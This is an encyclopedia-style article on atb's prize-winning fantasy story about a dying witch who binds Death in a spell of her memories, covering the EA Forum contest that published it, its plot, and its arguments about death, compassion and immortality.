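# "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing", a short story by atb

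## The contest and the publication of the story

"The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing" is a fantasy short story in which a dying witch traps Death in a spell made from her own memories, which Death must live through to get free. Its author posts under the username atb. The story won the $10,000 first prize in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2021 Creative Writing Contest and became public on 26 December, when the results came out. *Creative Writing Contest*, the forum's index page for the entries, lists an estimated reading time of about 28 minutes.

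Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. Its followers have worked mostly on global poverty, the treatment of farmed animals, and risks that could end or cripple civilisation. The EA Forum is the movement's main online discussion site. Most posts there are argument and research, and very few are fiction. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the contest and provided its first $10,000.

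### What the organisers wanted

Aaron Gertler, then on CEA's staff, launched the contest on 12 September 2021. In *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest*, Gertler (2021) argued that stories had been a key part of effective altruism's growth and gave four examples. One was "The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle", an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, which he thought had probably done more to launch the movement than any other piece of writing. Another was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction that introduced many readers to ideas about clear thinking and the dangers of AI. The other two, "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" and "500 Million, But Not A Single One More", also served as models for the contest. Gertler presented these claims as his impression as an organiser and cited no survey of how people had come to the movement.

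He thought there was too little short work. Plenty of "rational fiction" (stories about people who solve problems by thinking clearly) already existed, and much of it touched on EA themes. But it tended to spread its ideas over dozens of chapters, and few newcomers will give a stranger's web serial that many hours. CEA wanted pieces that people could finish in one sitting and that might lead them to find out more about the movement or a single idea within it. The forum's collection of the winning entries, *Winners of the Creative Writing Contest*, still opens with this passage.

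The contest had two categories, fiction and creative nonfiction. The model for fiction was "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's allegory about death. The model for creative nonfiction was "500 Million, But Not A Single One More", a short essay on the eradication of smallpox which, according to Gertler, people have read aloud to hundreds at conferences. Entries did not have to use effective altruism's jargon or address one of its popular causes, as long as they conveyed the core idea of "using evidence and reason to help others effectively". This flexibility mattered for the winning story, which never mentions the movement.

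Anyone could enter the contest, as often as they liked, with new or old work in English. Fan fiction and poetry were eligible, though Gertler warned that a poem would have to be especially good, since so few people read poetry for fun. There was no word limit, but entrants were advised that a piece too long to read in one sitting was less likely to win. People could also nominate someone else's work and receive a referral bonus of $150 if it won a prize or $50 if it received an honourable mention.

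For writers who wanted a starting point, Gertler suggested five subjects:

- someone who uses the analytical tools of EA to help a person they know with a fairly mundane problem;
- someone in a very different time or place who uses cause prioritisation (the comparison of problems by how much good one could do on each) to decide what to work on;
- someone who realises they were wrong, changes their mind, and does more good as a result;
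- a major historical event told as a myth or fable, but true at its core;
- a story about AI risk catchy enough to replace the one everybody already knows, about a machine that turns the world into paperclips.

Gertler added a pleading "Please?" to the last of these. The list bound nobody, and atb's story has no AI in it.

### The judges and their method

Five people judged the entries. Kelsey Piper was a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and wrote the blog The Unit of Caring. Alexander Wales had written the web serial *Worth the Candle*. DaystarEld had written *Pokemon: The Origin of Species* and hosted a podcast on writing rational fiction. Alicorn had written a good deal of fiction with concerns close to EA's. Gertler said he mostly wrote procedural forum posts but read a lot. Three of the five wrote fiction for the online readership that the contest hoped to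 draw on, and all five were already familiar with that world.

In a progress report of 14 October, *Creative Writing Contest*, Gertler said the judges would divide the submissions among themselves, recommend a few favourites to one another, and choose the winners by discussion. He had been offering writers feedback on drafts, and promised to pass any entry he had already seen to another judge. The contest then had 44 submissions, including tagged posts, nominations and private entries. More arrived before the deadline of 29 October, which the organisers had already moved back by two weeks after several people said the original one left too little time. In early November Gertler said each judge had about 35 submissions, with a preliminary round and a semifinal.

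Upvotes and comments on the forum did not affect the decision. One reader, Nathan Young, suggested an honourable mention for the most upvoted entry in each category if it had won nothing else, but the results include no such award. Excluding votes and comments made no practical difference to atb's story, because nobody on the forum could see it until the judging was over.

### Why the winning story was not public

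The original plan was for every entry to be posted on the forum. CEA wanted to find good stories, but it also wanted people to visit the site for new entries during the contest, comment on them, and read through the archive afterwards.

Two days after the launch, a commenter named WSCFriedman, who writes science fiction and fantasy, explained to Gertler that posting an entry online would make the story harder to sell. Magazines in the genre pay for the right to publish a story first, and they count anything that turns up in a web search as already published. Only a few outlets buy reprints, usually at about a seventh of the price. A writer who posted an entry and lost would therefore have given up the story's first publication rights for nothing, whereas a writer turned down by a magazine could try the next one. WSCFriedman thought he might enter anyway, since he believed in effective altruism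 and single short stories do not sell for much, but he pointed out that the profit motive worked against the contest's aims.

Gertler first responded with a compromise in which authors would post their entries, and those who did not win could turn them back into drafts that search engines would not find. WSCFriedman doubted this would work, because most publishers consider a story already published even if it appeared only in an obscure magazine that sold ten copies. Another commenter, Charles He, said that people often archive and copy forum pages, and that an author who took a story down and then told an editor it was unpublished would be doing something close to fraud. WSCFriedman proposed a password-protected forum like the one the publisher Baen uses to take submissions. At the end of September a third writer, Ideopunk, said they would probably not enter the contest unless they could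 submit privately.

On 1 October Gertler opened a private submission form. CEA would publish entries sent through it only if they won. WSCFriedman and Ideopunk both used the form.

Gertler (2021), in *Creative Writing Contest*, announced the results on 26 December and explained that some of the winners had entered privately so that they could send their work elsewhere if it won nothing. He posted those entries to the forum at the same time, including atb's first-prize story, and gave each one the date its author had submitted it. The story's date on the forum is therefore slightly misleading. The submission form opened on 1 October and the contest closed on 29 October, so atb must have submitted the story in October 2021, but forum readers could not have seen it there until late December.

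The public route had critics. Linch, a regular on the forum, preferred that fiction not appear as separate posts unless someone had vetted it first. Larks, another commenter, worried that newcomers who expected serious discussion of ideas would mistake the forum for a fan-fiction archive. Gertler set up a thread where people could nominate work without giving it a separate post, and showed readers how to hide the entries. Stewart C Baker, a professional science fiction writer, objected to a rule that encouraged people to paste other authors' stories into the forum in full. Gertler changed it to require the author's explicit permission or a suitable open licence.

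### The prizes

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a donor, added $12,000 to CEA's original $10,000, bringing the prize money to $22,000. The advertised prizes were one first prize of $10,000, two second prizes of $3,000, four third prizes of $1,000 and eight honourable mentions of $250. Gertler had also promised that if fiction took first prize, at least one of the second prizes would go to nonfiction, and vice versa.

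A work of fiction came first and two more tied for second, which made that promise awkward to keep. To honor it without breaking the tie, the judges added a third second prize for the highest-scoring piece of nonfiction and cut the third prizes from four to three. The extra second prize added $3,000 and the dropped third prize saved $1,000, bringing the total to $24,000.

| Prize | Advertised | Awarded | Winners |
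|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × $10,000 | 1 × $10,000 | "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing" by atb |
| Second | 2 × $3,000 | 3 × $3,000 | "The Toba Supervolcanic Eruption" by Jackson Wagner; "Counting the Living" by apprenticebard; "Do Good Better" by Andrew Kao |
| Third | 4 × $1,000 | 3 × $1,000 | "Noumenon" by Ben Stewart; "I See Dead Kids" by Eneasz Brodski; "The Detection" by Raymond D |
| Honourable mention | 8 × $250 | 8 × $250 | Eight entries, among them "The Reset Button" by Joshua Ingle and "Brighter than Today" by Raymond Arnold |
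| Total | $22,000 | $24,000 | |

Wagner's piece on the Toba eruption was the nonfiction entry. Two of the honourable mentions were nominations, which under the announced terms would add $100 in referral bonuses to the total.

Gertler had left CEA by the time of the results and handed any plans for the winning entries to a successor. He expected CEA to share them widely on social media and perhaps to use some in its online resources, with the authors' permission. The contest's aim raises the question of whether such stories reach people who don't already know the movement. When DaystarEld later set up a separate competition for fables about AI, one reader worried in the comments on *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest* that the entries would stay inside the EA blogosphere. A top-three winner of the earlier Creative Writing Contest shared the concern.

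### What atb has said

atb has said little on the forum. In replies to readers under the story, atb wrote that they had only recently begun sending stories out, had nothing else online yet, and had some pieces under consideration at online magazines. That is a good reason to protect first publication rights, which fits atb's choice of the private form. When later asked for news, atb had no publications to report but was still submitting work, and promised to post a link if a magazine accepted something.

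The one other biographical detail, that atb is "an academic and a writer", comes from a dispute about copyright. West (2022), in *Changing Licences on the EA Forum*, proposed putting everything on the forum under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone share and adapt a text if they credit its author. West's version ruled out commercial use, but many commenters wanted to remove that restriction. On 9 October 2022 atb explained how a fully open licence could harm people who write for a living. Some academic journals accept a paper only if its author takes earlier drafts offline, which the author may be unable to do after licensing a draft to everyone. Other publishers want exclusive commercial rights for a time. A novelist who posted a first chapter might find that anyone could make money from the characters. atb said that such a rule would make atb much less likely to post directly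 to the forum, but admitted to being an infrequent poster already.

The forum's managers sided with the majority. The policy they announced in *New Forum License* requires everything posted from 1 December 2022 to be open to reuse, including commercial use. By then atb's story had been public for almost a year, and atb had told readers they could translate it for non-commercial purposes.

atb cautioned readers who hoped for similar stories that the others come from different motives and that people who liked this one might not enjoy them.

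## What happens in the story, and how the witch's plan works

The story opens at a café table in a Melbourne laneway, eighteen minutes after Death has come for a witch who turned forty the week before. She has woven a spell like a spider's web to keep Death away, and Death has stopped to admire it. Other powerful people have fought back by throwing fire or offering up innocents disguised as themselves, and one wizard tried a love spell, which was pointless because Death already loves everyone. Nobody before the witch had made a web that might trap Death.

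Death tells the witch that her attempt will fail, and she agrees that it probably will. Death assumes she would rather go out fighting, as so many others have said, but she finds that silly. She wants more time to enjoy the laneway, with its graffiti and crowded tables, and she points out that the other people Death has to visit also gain every minute Death spends on her. Then she asks Death to leave everyone alone for good. Death replies that this will fail too, and she says that at least it gained her a few seconds. She stalls from the start, and by the end of the story Death has learned to do the same.

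### The trap

Death starts on the web twenty-one minutes after arriving and expects to need nine minutes and fifty seconds, but needs only six. Disappointed, Death pauses before the last strand, half hoping that the witch will say something to delay the end, but she only smiles and sips her coffee. When Death breaks the strand, the whole web stitches itself back together. Death had become enmeshed in it while taking it apart, so the regrowing web binds much of Death's power. The first web was bait, which would explain why it was so weak, although atb never confirms that the witch made it easy on purpose.

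The restored spell has hundreds of threads, and a few dozen of them form the frame that holds the rest. Each thread in the frame is a frame-memory, a moment from the witch's life that she has turned into a strand of the web. To cut one, Death must live through it, and while inside it Death forgets being Death. The witch tells Death part of her purpose. People say your life flashes before your eyes when you die, but she has already lived hers, so she wants Death to see it instead. "I want you to understand," she says. Death asks whether she thinks this will persuade them to spare her, and she shrugs.

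The forgetting makes the spell powerful because it leaves Death with only the child's point of view inside the memory. Death has watched many human lives before, but from outside, where it could observe a frightened child without feeling responsible for anything.

### Four memories and their effects

In the first memory she is eight, and takes a forbidden shortcut home through a park because her father will smack her if she is late. Five boys are rolling down a hill. One of them asks if she wants a turn, and the others laugh. The smallest boy says that girls don't roll down hills. She takes this as a challenge, and only years later understands that he was clumsily offering her a way out. She rolls down from higher up than any of the boys had dared to, and gets home with a grass stain on her shirt.

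Her father sees the stain, and she is afraid and tells him that some boys pushed her. He makes her pick them out in the school yearbook and calls the principal. The next day the principal gives her a chance to say she got mixed up, but she knows he would then call her father again, so she repeats the lie. The smallest boy then confesses to something he didn't do. He adds that it may have happened so fast that she got confused, which clears the other four without exposing her. He serves a month of detention without complaint, and she never tracks him down to apologise or thank him.

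When Death comes out of this memory, they feel a need to justify themselves for the first time. They cite a line from the Roman poet Ovid about nothing perishing, which the witch easily refutes. Death's need to argue matters more than the weakness of the argument. A few minutes earlier they were telling the witch that she would fail, and now they are defending their work to the person they have come to kill.

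The second memory takes place on a sheep farm at the edge of the outback, where she and three other seventeen-year-olds have volunteered for a month. She spends two hours herding a stray ram back to the others, and by the end is muttering about how tasty it will be. The next day the farmer takes the four of them to the killing pen, and she suspects that the animal inside is the same ram. The boy with the knife is scared. The ram leaps the fence and catches a horn in a discarded rope. After its throat is cut, it breaks free again and dies slowly and messily. The other two boys laugh. The farmer takes the blame to spare the shaking boy, as someone does for another person in the first memory, and gives him the afternoon off. She stays to help skin the carcass.

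That night she can't sleep. She reasons that if the boys were wrong to laugh, the ram's suffering must have mattered, and if it mattered, she has to question her own meat-eating as well as their laughter. She had joked about eating this ram the day before, but after that night she never eats meat again.

Afterwards Death is briefly unsure whose thoughts they are thinking. They reflect that the witch had learned no new fact on the farm and had only seen an old one differently. Then they notice that they have tilted their head to match hers. This bothers them, so they start a debate about whether death gives life meaning, hoping the words will ground them. The debate ends with Death looking pointedly at the cakes in front of the witch until she slides one across the table.

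The third and fourth memories are the beginning and end of one relationship. At twenty-seven she goes on a blind date with Amaechi, who takes her on the old wooden rollercoaster at Luna Park, where he once worked the brakes, and then to a breakwater where penguins come ashore at dusk. On the way back he tells her that he has sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that puts him in agony every six months or so and will shorten his life. Other partners have left when they found out. She fights back tears at the thought of his pain and asks if he is free on Friday.

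Those tears foreshadow the breakup. During a later stay in hospital, he sees her only once and hears from her less than usual. He breaks up with her at a bar by the beach. He says that seeing him in pain hurt her so much that she couldn't cope, and that he needed someone who could be there. She says she can change, then realises that he would be the one to suffer while she learned, and lets him go. Drunk and alone on the breakwater, she tells a passing penguin what the evening has taught her about empathy and compassion, ending with "Compassion is action."

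Death comes out of this pair of memories with something like a headache and finds a black and white cat on the witch's lap. Cats aren't supposed to notice anything inside the shroud that hides Death, but the witch has breached it with a spell and lured the cat over with a tin of tuna. Death doesn't trust cats, suspects that the witch is using this one to unsettle them, and starts to wonder what she doesn't want them to work out.

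### The bargain

Death begins with their existing belief that the witch isn't planning to survive, because she can't win and is too clever not to know it. She answers with a nursery rhyme, which FCIT's *For Every Evil Under the Sun* traces to *Mother Goose's Melody*, a collection published in London in 1765. According to the rhyme, if an evil has a remedy, you should try to find it, and if it has none, you should never mind it. The witch accepts that her own death has no remedy, but she admits, with her first flash of anger, that she can't help minding it. She does mean to look for a remedy for death as everyone's fate.

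Death then sees that the memories are all about kindness, and that each one makes Death a little more like the witch. Death turns to the cat and repeats the words the witch once said to the penguin. The change won't be enough to save the witch, but she hopes it will one day lead Death to spare others who don't want to die.

When she is found out, she proposes a deal. She estimates that Death needs about four more hours to unweave the spell. Death thinks that sounds right but haggles anyway, in case there is a trap. She offers to let the spell collapse at once if Death will give three extra hours of life to someone of Death's choosing who isn't ready to die. Death would still save about an hour overall.

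The trade looks bad for the witch. She gives up four hours of a life she has said she treasures, and one stranger gains three. If her earlier remark about the other people on Death's round is literally true, she also ends a delay that was helping all of them. The deal makes sense only if its effect on Death is worth more than the lost time.

Death slowly reasons aloud to the same conclusion. The remaining memories won't change Death the way the first four did, because Death now knows how the spell works, but voluntarily prolonging a life will change them "more than the spell ever could". atb doesn't argue for either claim, but both have parallels outside the story.

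The first resembles a finding about persuasion. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in which researchers warned people that someone was about to try to change their minds. People who had been warned tended to strengthen their own views and resist the message when it arrived. But on subjects they cared little about, the warning could move them towards the other side before the message came, presumably because they wanted to avoid feeling gullible later. Death cares about the subject here, so resistance is more likely. The comparison is loose, because a person listening to a speech can argue back in their head, while Death forgets everything while inside a memory and could only start resisting afterwards.

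The second claim is much older. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that we acquire virtues by exercising them, as people become builders by building. In the memories, Death experiences other people's kindness, and under the bargain Death would have to perform some themselves. But Aristotle was writing about habits, which take more than one act to form. He also thought that some things cannot form habits at all. A stone falls by nature, and throwing it upwards ten thousand times will not train it to rise. The witch is gambling that Death is more like the apprentice builder than the stone, though she said at the start that Death can't question their purpose.

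Modern experiments partly support the claim. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who act against their own views feel an uncomfortable conflict and often resolve it by changing their views, especially when they felt free to refuse. *A multilab replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. In most of the labs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students wrote essays in favour of raising their own tuition fees. Their attitudes shifted compared with those of students who wrote about something neutral, but whether the experimenters had given them a choice made no significant difference. This is some evidence that acting against one's views changes them, but it gives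 less support to Death's emphasis on acting voluntarily. Writing an essay and filling in a questionnaire are also very different from making a decision about somebody's life.

Death does not think the deal will change them enough to matter, because they have existed for billions of years and no single choice defines them. The witch replies that she only needs to contribute a little to a change that many other people will continue. Death asks why she would say this if she wants them to accept, and she suggests that she may already know Death will. Death finds that they have already decided to accept, and can't tell whether the spell has changed them or the offer is just a good one.

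The witch may also have planned to be caught. She has the terms of the deal ready as soon as Death works out her purpose, and her surrender ("you caught me") is plainly a joke. If so, she uses the same trick twice. Death's success in taking apart the first web binds them to the second, and their success in seeing through the second makes the bargain possible. But atb never shows her thoughts, so she could equally be improvising well.

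### The witch's last request

Death is sad to have decided, because the conversation and the life will soon be over. The witch sees this and forgives Death before Death has formally accepted. Then she speaks the words that break the spell and announces that she has fulfilled her part of their agreement.

Death asks if she is ready. She isn't, and asks how it will happen. Death says there will be no pain. When she points out that this doesn't answer her question, they reluctantly tell her it will be a stroke. She then asks for a favour, and Death listens, despite knowing they shouldn't allow any more delay. She wants Death to think of her when they sit across from the next person who changes them a little, to remember that the person will be terrified however brave they seem, and to find the person a cat to hold if possible.

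The favour is kind and also useful to her plan. The spell is gone, along with the memories that Death never entered, but Death has now promised to keep remembering her. The request also presupposes that there will be a next person.

Death suggests that she close her eyes. She asks whether that is for her sake or for theirs, and Death doesn't know. She keeps them open, scratching the cat behind the ears, until Death touches her forehead and she dies.

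### The fourth hour

Some weeks later Death comes for a man of eighty-four who is dying of cancer in hospital. His wife keeps telling him that their son Nathan is on his way, but Nathan is hundreds of kilometres away and the man has no time left. If the man had three more hours, Nathan might arrive in time. Death decides to settle the debt here and sits down on a plastic chair in the corner with a book of sudokus from the gift shop.

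The three hours pass and Nathan hasn't come. Death closes the book, stands up and steps towards the bed. Then they wonder what the witch would say, and think she would probably try to distract them, perhaps by declaring it an atrocity to stop in the middle of a sudoku. Death agrees and sits back down. They finish the puzzle ten minutes later and decide they ought to do the hardest one in the book as well. They have almost solved it when Nathan walks in, apologises for being late as always, and tells his father he loves him. The man smiles. Death fills in the last square, says they have fulfilled their part in the accord, and takes the man four hours after he was due to die.

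The fourth hour is the first sign that the witch's plan is working, because nobody required it. Death owed the first three hours and would have honestly kept the bargain even if the memories had left no trace. Choosing a man who was waiting for his son was considerate, but the bargain required Death to choose someone. Death took apart the first web without enjoying the work or slowing down, but in the hospital reluctance slows them down. Nobody is there to talk them into it, so Death has to supply the witch's side of the conversation, including the joke.

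The arithmetic supports this reading. Death was to gain four hours from the deal and give back three, keeping one. By waiting for Nathan, Death gives up that hour too, so the man receives as much time as the witch gave up.

The witch hoped that Death would one day spare people, but Death gives the man only one more hour, though they do wait until he has what he was holding on for. Death never admits to showing mercy and uses an unfinished sudoku as an excuse for the delay. Without an excuse, they may not be kind next time. It's also unclear which part of the plan worked. The memories, the three hours of waiting and Death's fondness for the witch could each explain the fourth hour. Death may also have been soft all along, since they were half hoping for a delay before they had entered any of the memories. The story ends after this one delay, so it doesn't show whether the change lasts.

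### How atb tells it

Outside the memories, atb keeps to Death's point of view. Readers learn what the witch is doing when Death does, and have to judge her by her shrugs and jokes. Her fear, the obvious subject for a story about a dying woman, therefore stays partly hidden until she admits to it in her last request. Inside a memory, the prose doesn't mention Death. For a few pages there is only a girl on a hill or a woman at a bar, so readers experience something close to what the spell does to Death.

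The witch has no name. In the memories, atb calls her the "not-yet-witch", then the "still-not-witch", and at twenty-seven the "fledgling-witch". These labels remind the reader of the end of her life while she is still a child, and they suit memories she has chosen because they made her who she is. None of the four scenes shows her learning magic, and atb depicts her growing up almost entirely through how she treats others.

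Much of the humour comes from Death's ordinary tastes. Death takes three shots of vanilla syrup in their coffee, which the witch says she found out by Googling it. When she asks what humanity looks like at its best, Death names the actor Idris Elba. The jokes keep a story with a beaten child, a botched slaughter and two deathbeds from becoming solemn. They also prepare the ending by making it plausible that Death, who has views on coffee and cats, would refuse to leave a sudoku unfinished.

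The "beautiful thing" of the title is most obviously the spell, which Death admires from the first paragraphs and then has to take apart. The spell's frame is made of the witch's memories, and destroying it will kill her, so Death is unweaving her life as well. Death undoes only four of the strands holding the spell together before the witch brings down the rest herself, and by then the work has begun to affect Death too.

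## What the story argues about death, compassion and shared effort

When a reader praised the witch for doing all this for other people, atb explained why they had written the story. In some of the stories atb knew about a magic user meeting Death, death is something to welcome. In others, a character who resists it is selfish, or at least too focused on their own case. atb wanted to see the same meeting based on a different view of death, one that most EA Forum readers would recognise but that atb had not come across in such stories. atb gave no titles, but J. K. Rowling's "The Tale of the Three Brothers" fits. Two brothers die soon after trying to outwit Death, and the third lives to old age and then greets Death as a friend.

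The witch asks Death to leave everyone alone and later gives up her own last hours for a stranger, so it would be hard to call her selfish. She accepts that she will die, but she doesn't welcome death or accept that she ought to die. Stories of this kind often treat these two kinds of acceptance as the same.

### Persuading Death or destroying it

In *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, Bostrom (2005) had already attacked what he calls "deathist" stories, which encourage people to accept death passively. In his fable, a dragon eats ten thousand people a day, and later a hundred thousand. People have grown so used to this that the king worries mostly about how to transport the victims. Then scientists discover a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, and after a twelve-year project they kill it with a missile. The king's first regret is that they didn't start sooner. The dragon stands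 for ageing, and Bostrom concludes that we have compelling moral reasons to look for a cure.

Nobody in Bostrom's fable wins the dragon over, whereas atb's Death enjoys cake and changes their mind. This makes atb's story less useful as a guide to action, since real death can't be persuaded, while Bostrom's readers can support research on ageing. Readers of atb's story can still learn from its attitude that dying before you are ready is a loss, and that people can make progress together on a problem too big for any one of them. One reader added a short continuation in which engineers try to trap Death with a machine under a hospital bed, and atb called it perhaps "a logical next step".

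Bostrom counts about 70 deaths a minute and calls the search for a cure urgent, while the witch is prepared to wait a millennium. He wants more healthy years and says extra years of sickness would be pointless, but she never separates dying from ageing or illness. The old man in the hospital would still have had cancer if Death had spared him for good, so her remedy would need medicine as well.

### Three arguments with Death

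Death's first defence is Ovid's line that everything changes and nothing perishes. Ovid has the philosopher Pythagoras say this in a speech in Book 15 of the *Metamorphoses*. Pythagoras means that souls survive by moving between bodies, including those of animals, and he urges his listeners to stop eating meat. The witch gives up meat in the next memory, though atb doesn't point out the connection.

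She starts her reply by ruling out souls, since she and Death both know that no spirit outlives the body. She then considers matter. Ovid's atoms may still be drifting about, and some of his water may be in her coffee, but Ovid was not his atoms. She doesn't say what he was, but her argument works as long as it ended when the atoms scattered.

A commenter who critiques stories objected to the first step. They thought it premature to rule out an afterlife in a world with a personified Death and magic that can store conscious experience. They also asked whether Ovid hadn't just spoken with Death's voice. atb answered that the witch presumably knows things the reader doesn't. The commenter saw that atb intended this, but still thought the witch sounded like someone preaching materialism who ought to know better.

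The scene supports atb on this point. Death would know if spirits survived and wants to win the argument, yet doesn't contradict the witch. The point about stored experience is harder to dismiss. The spell preserves moments of her life so fully that Death can live them, and Death later has trouble telling their own thoughts from hers. So something of her besides atoms does carry on in Death. But a few dozen moments are much less than a person, and she never treats them as a way to survive.

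Death next mentions the view that death gives life meaning. The witch agrees that it does, but says that so do family, friends, spellcasting, sunsets and good baking. Knowing that she would die sometimes affected what she did, but mostly she didn't think about it. This is a good answer to the claim that life would be meaningless without death. It is weaker against the idea that limited time shapes what we care about even when we aren't thinking about it, because her not thinking about death doesn't rule that out. But even if that idea is right, it doesn't require a life to end with a stroke at forty.

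Bostrom is much less sympathetic to this idea. Orators in his fable say that ending up in the dragon's stomach is part of the meaning of being human. The king's adviser on morality makes a similar speech, in phrases that Bostrom says he took mostly verbatim from real writers, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass. atb treats the view more fairly by letting the witch concede part of it.

Death's third argument is that people who lived forever would slowly lose their joy as more and more of the world became mundane. The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known case for this in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) summarizes his case and then argues against it. Williams's example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has drunk an elixir of life. By his count she is 342 and has been 42 for three centuries. Everything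 that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. Bored and cold, she refuses the next dose and dies.

Williams explained her state by distinguishing two kinds of desire. He called a desire conditional if someone has it only on the assumption that they will go on living, as they may want food or pain relief. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up, is itself a reason to go on living. He thought anyone with a recognisable human character would eventually run out of categorical desires.

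John Martin Fischer first replied in 1994. According to the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), he argued that some pleasures wear out but people can enjoy others endlessly if they space them sensibly. In the later paper, he and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin also pointed to projects aimed at something beyond oneself, since new diseases keep appearing for doctors to cure and people keep writing new novels. They suspect that Williams's side pictures life as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal reader must one day finish. They also quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who thinks the outcome would depend on the person, since some people find nearly everything interesting.

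Nobody has lived long enough to test these claims. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin give good reasons to doubt that boredom is inevitable, but they can't show how common it would be. The witch's view doesn't depend on the answer, because she wants everyone to live as long as they like and then ring Death up and invite them to tea. Elina Makropulos had much the same choice, and she chose to die when she had had enough. Williams's theory even explains why the witch's own death is bad for her, since at forty she still has plenty of reasons to go on living.

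In a related criticism, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued, according to the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), that Williams's reasoning applies to a very long life as much as to an endless one. If so, boredom is a reason to let people stop living at some point, but it doesn't justify Death coming sooner. The word "ready" is the difficult part of the witch's proposal, because depression can temporarily take away the wish to live, and a family can make an old person feel like a burden. She doesn't discuss how Death would tell whether someone is really ready.

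### When empathy gets in the way

The witch's distress at Amaechi's pain ends their relationship. She later concludes that empathy is "sometimes" the enemy of compassion, and that compassion means moving towards another person's pain.

That last phrase confused one reader, who thought from the context that the witch should be talking about relieving pain, not feeling it. atb agreed that it didn't quite work. They had meant both thinking about someone's pain without flinching and acting to ease it instead of running away. But they conceded that the phrase could also be read as feeling the pain more deeply, which is close to the opposite of what the witch has learned. atb couldn't find a better wording and left the line alone for the time being. They told another reader that emotional empathy had come more naturally to them than compassion when they were growing up.

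The psychologist Paul Bloom drew nearly the same distinction in his 2014 essay "Against Empathy". In the definitions quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*, empathy is feeling another person's pain, and compassion is a more distanced kindness and concern. Bloom separates both from "cognitive empathy", working out what other people think and want. He later expanded the essay into a book that also covers close relationships. According to The American Scholar's *Feeling No Pain*, he argues in it that expecting one person to feel too much of another's pain leads to burnout and resentment. Amaechi's complaint is similar, but he is the patient, and he ends up having to do without her.

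Bloom's ideal is more detached than atb's, though. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy* describes it as compassion based on rational deliberation and cost-benefit analysis, with effective altruism as his model. Amaechi, by contrast, wants someone to visit him in hospital. The American Scholar's reviewer also found Bloom's terms slippery, because most people who praise empathy already mean something like compassion. The witch largely avoids this problem, since the reader has just seen which kind of empathy she means.

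Some experimental evidence supports her. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, Klimecki-Lenz and colleagues (2014) trained one group first in empathy, meaning sharing other people's feelings, and then in compassion. A control group learned memory techniques. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that the 25 women in the first group and 28 in the second had no experience of meditation, and that both groups took two one-day courses of six hours each and practised at home. Participants watched videos of people suffering. Empathy training made them feel worse as they watched. Compassion training then reversed this, increased their positive feelings and raised activity in a different set of brain regions.

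The study was small, and the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. Everyone in the first group took the empathy course before learning compassion, so the results can't show how well compassion training would work without it. The reported results cover people's feelings and brain activity while they watched videos, whereas the witch insists that compassion is action. They support the first of atb's two meanings, that people can learn to face pain without being overwhelmed, but don't test the second.

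She also calls compassion a skill. Neuroscientists have approached it in a similar way. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* reports that they began with Buddhist monks who had practised for years or decades, much as other researchers had studied musicians. For beginners the gains look modest. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a randomised trial of training by app, found that compassion for others rose by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Empathy improved too, so the two are not always at odds. In the 2014 study, people who practised more at home did no better, which is odd for a skill, but a group of 25 could easily be too small to show a real effect.

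### From the boys' laughter to the ram

The witch gave up meat because she decided the boys' laughter could only be wrong if the ram's suffering mattered. But Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it makes people crueller to one another, and on that view the laughter could be wrong even if the ram's suffering didn't matter in itself. It could also be wrong because the boys were laughing in front of a frightened friend covered in blood. Still, most people who hate to see an animal suffer would say they mind for the animal's sake, and the witch plainly does.

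A bigger gap separates the ram's suffering from her decision not to eat meat. The killing was botched, so someone could respond by demanding better slaughter and keep eating lamb, and atb doesn't answer that objection. The scene is a believable account of how a seventeen-year-old changes her mind, but a reader who eats meat could accept everything she says about the laughter and still disagree with her about eating meat.

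### Can many people each change Death a little?

The witch supports her hope of gradually changing Death with examples of what people have done together. Humanity got rid of smallpox and reached the moon, though no one person did either alone. She reasons that if enough people each change Death slightly, even if it takes billions, then one day nobody will have to die before they are ready.

This works only if the changes last and point in the same direction. Suppose each person shifts Death's attitude by the same small amount. If every shift lasts and makes Death kinder, a billion people have a billion times the effect of one. If each shift is equally likely to make Death kinder or harsher, most of them cancel out, and a billion people typically move Death only about 32,000 times as far as one person (the square root of a billion). If one per cent of the accumulated change faded between each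 person and the next, the total could never exceed a hundred times a single shift, however many people took part.

The people who eradicated smallpox could count cases and tell each other what worked, but the people who meet Death can't share what they learned afterwards, so any progress they make together depends on what Death remembers. Death's promise to think of the protagonist helps with this. She has less control over which way Death changes, since hostile meetings with other people might undo her work, but Death has been through many such meetings and still loves everyone.

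She supports her argument by pointing out that 100 billion humans have lived. Toby Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* cites the same rough estimate. Death works out that these lives add up to more than a trillion years, which makes their own billions look like an eyeblink. The sum is right if people have lived for more than ten years on average, and they very probably have, even though so many died as children. But most of those years overlapped. Humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years, a tiny part of Death's existence, so the total is weak evidence of how quickly humans could change Death's habits.

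Nearly all of the 100 billion are also already dead and can't help her, so she needs people who have yet to die. There will be plenty of them, since a billion people die in about 27 years at Bostrom's rate of 70 deaths a minute. Her success depends on how many of them can affect Death at all.

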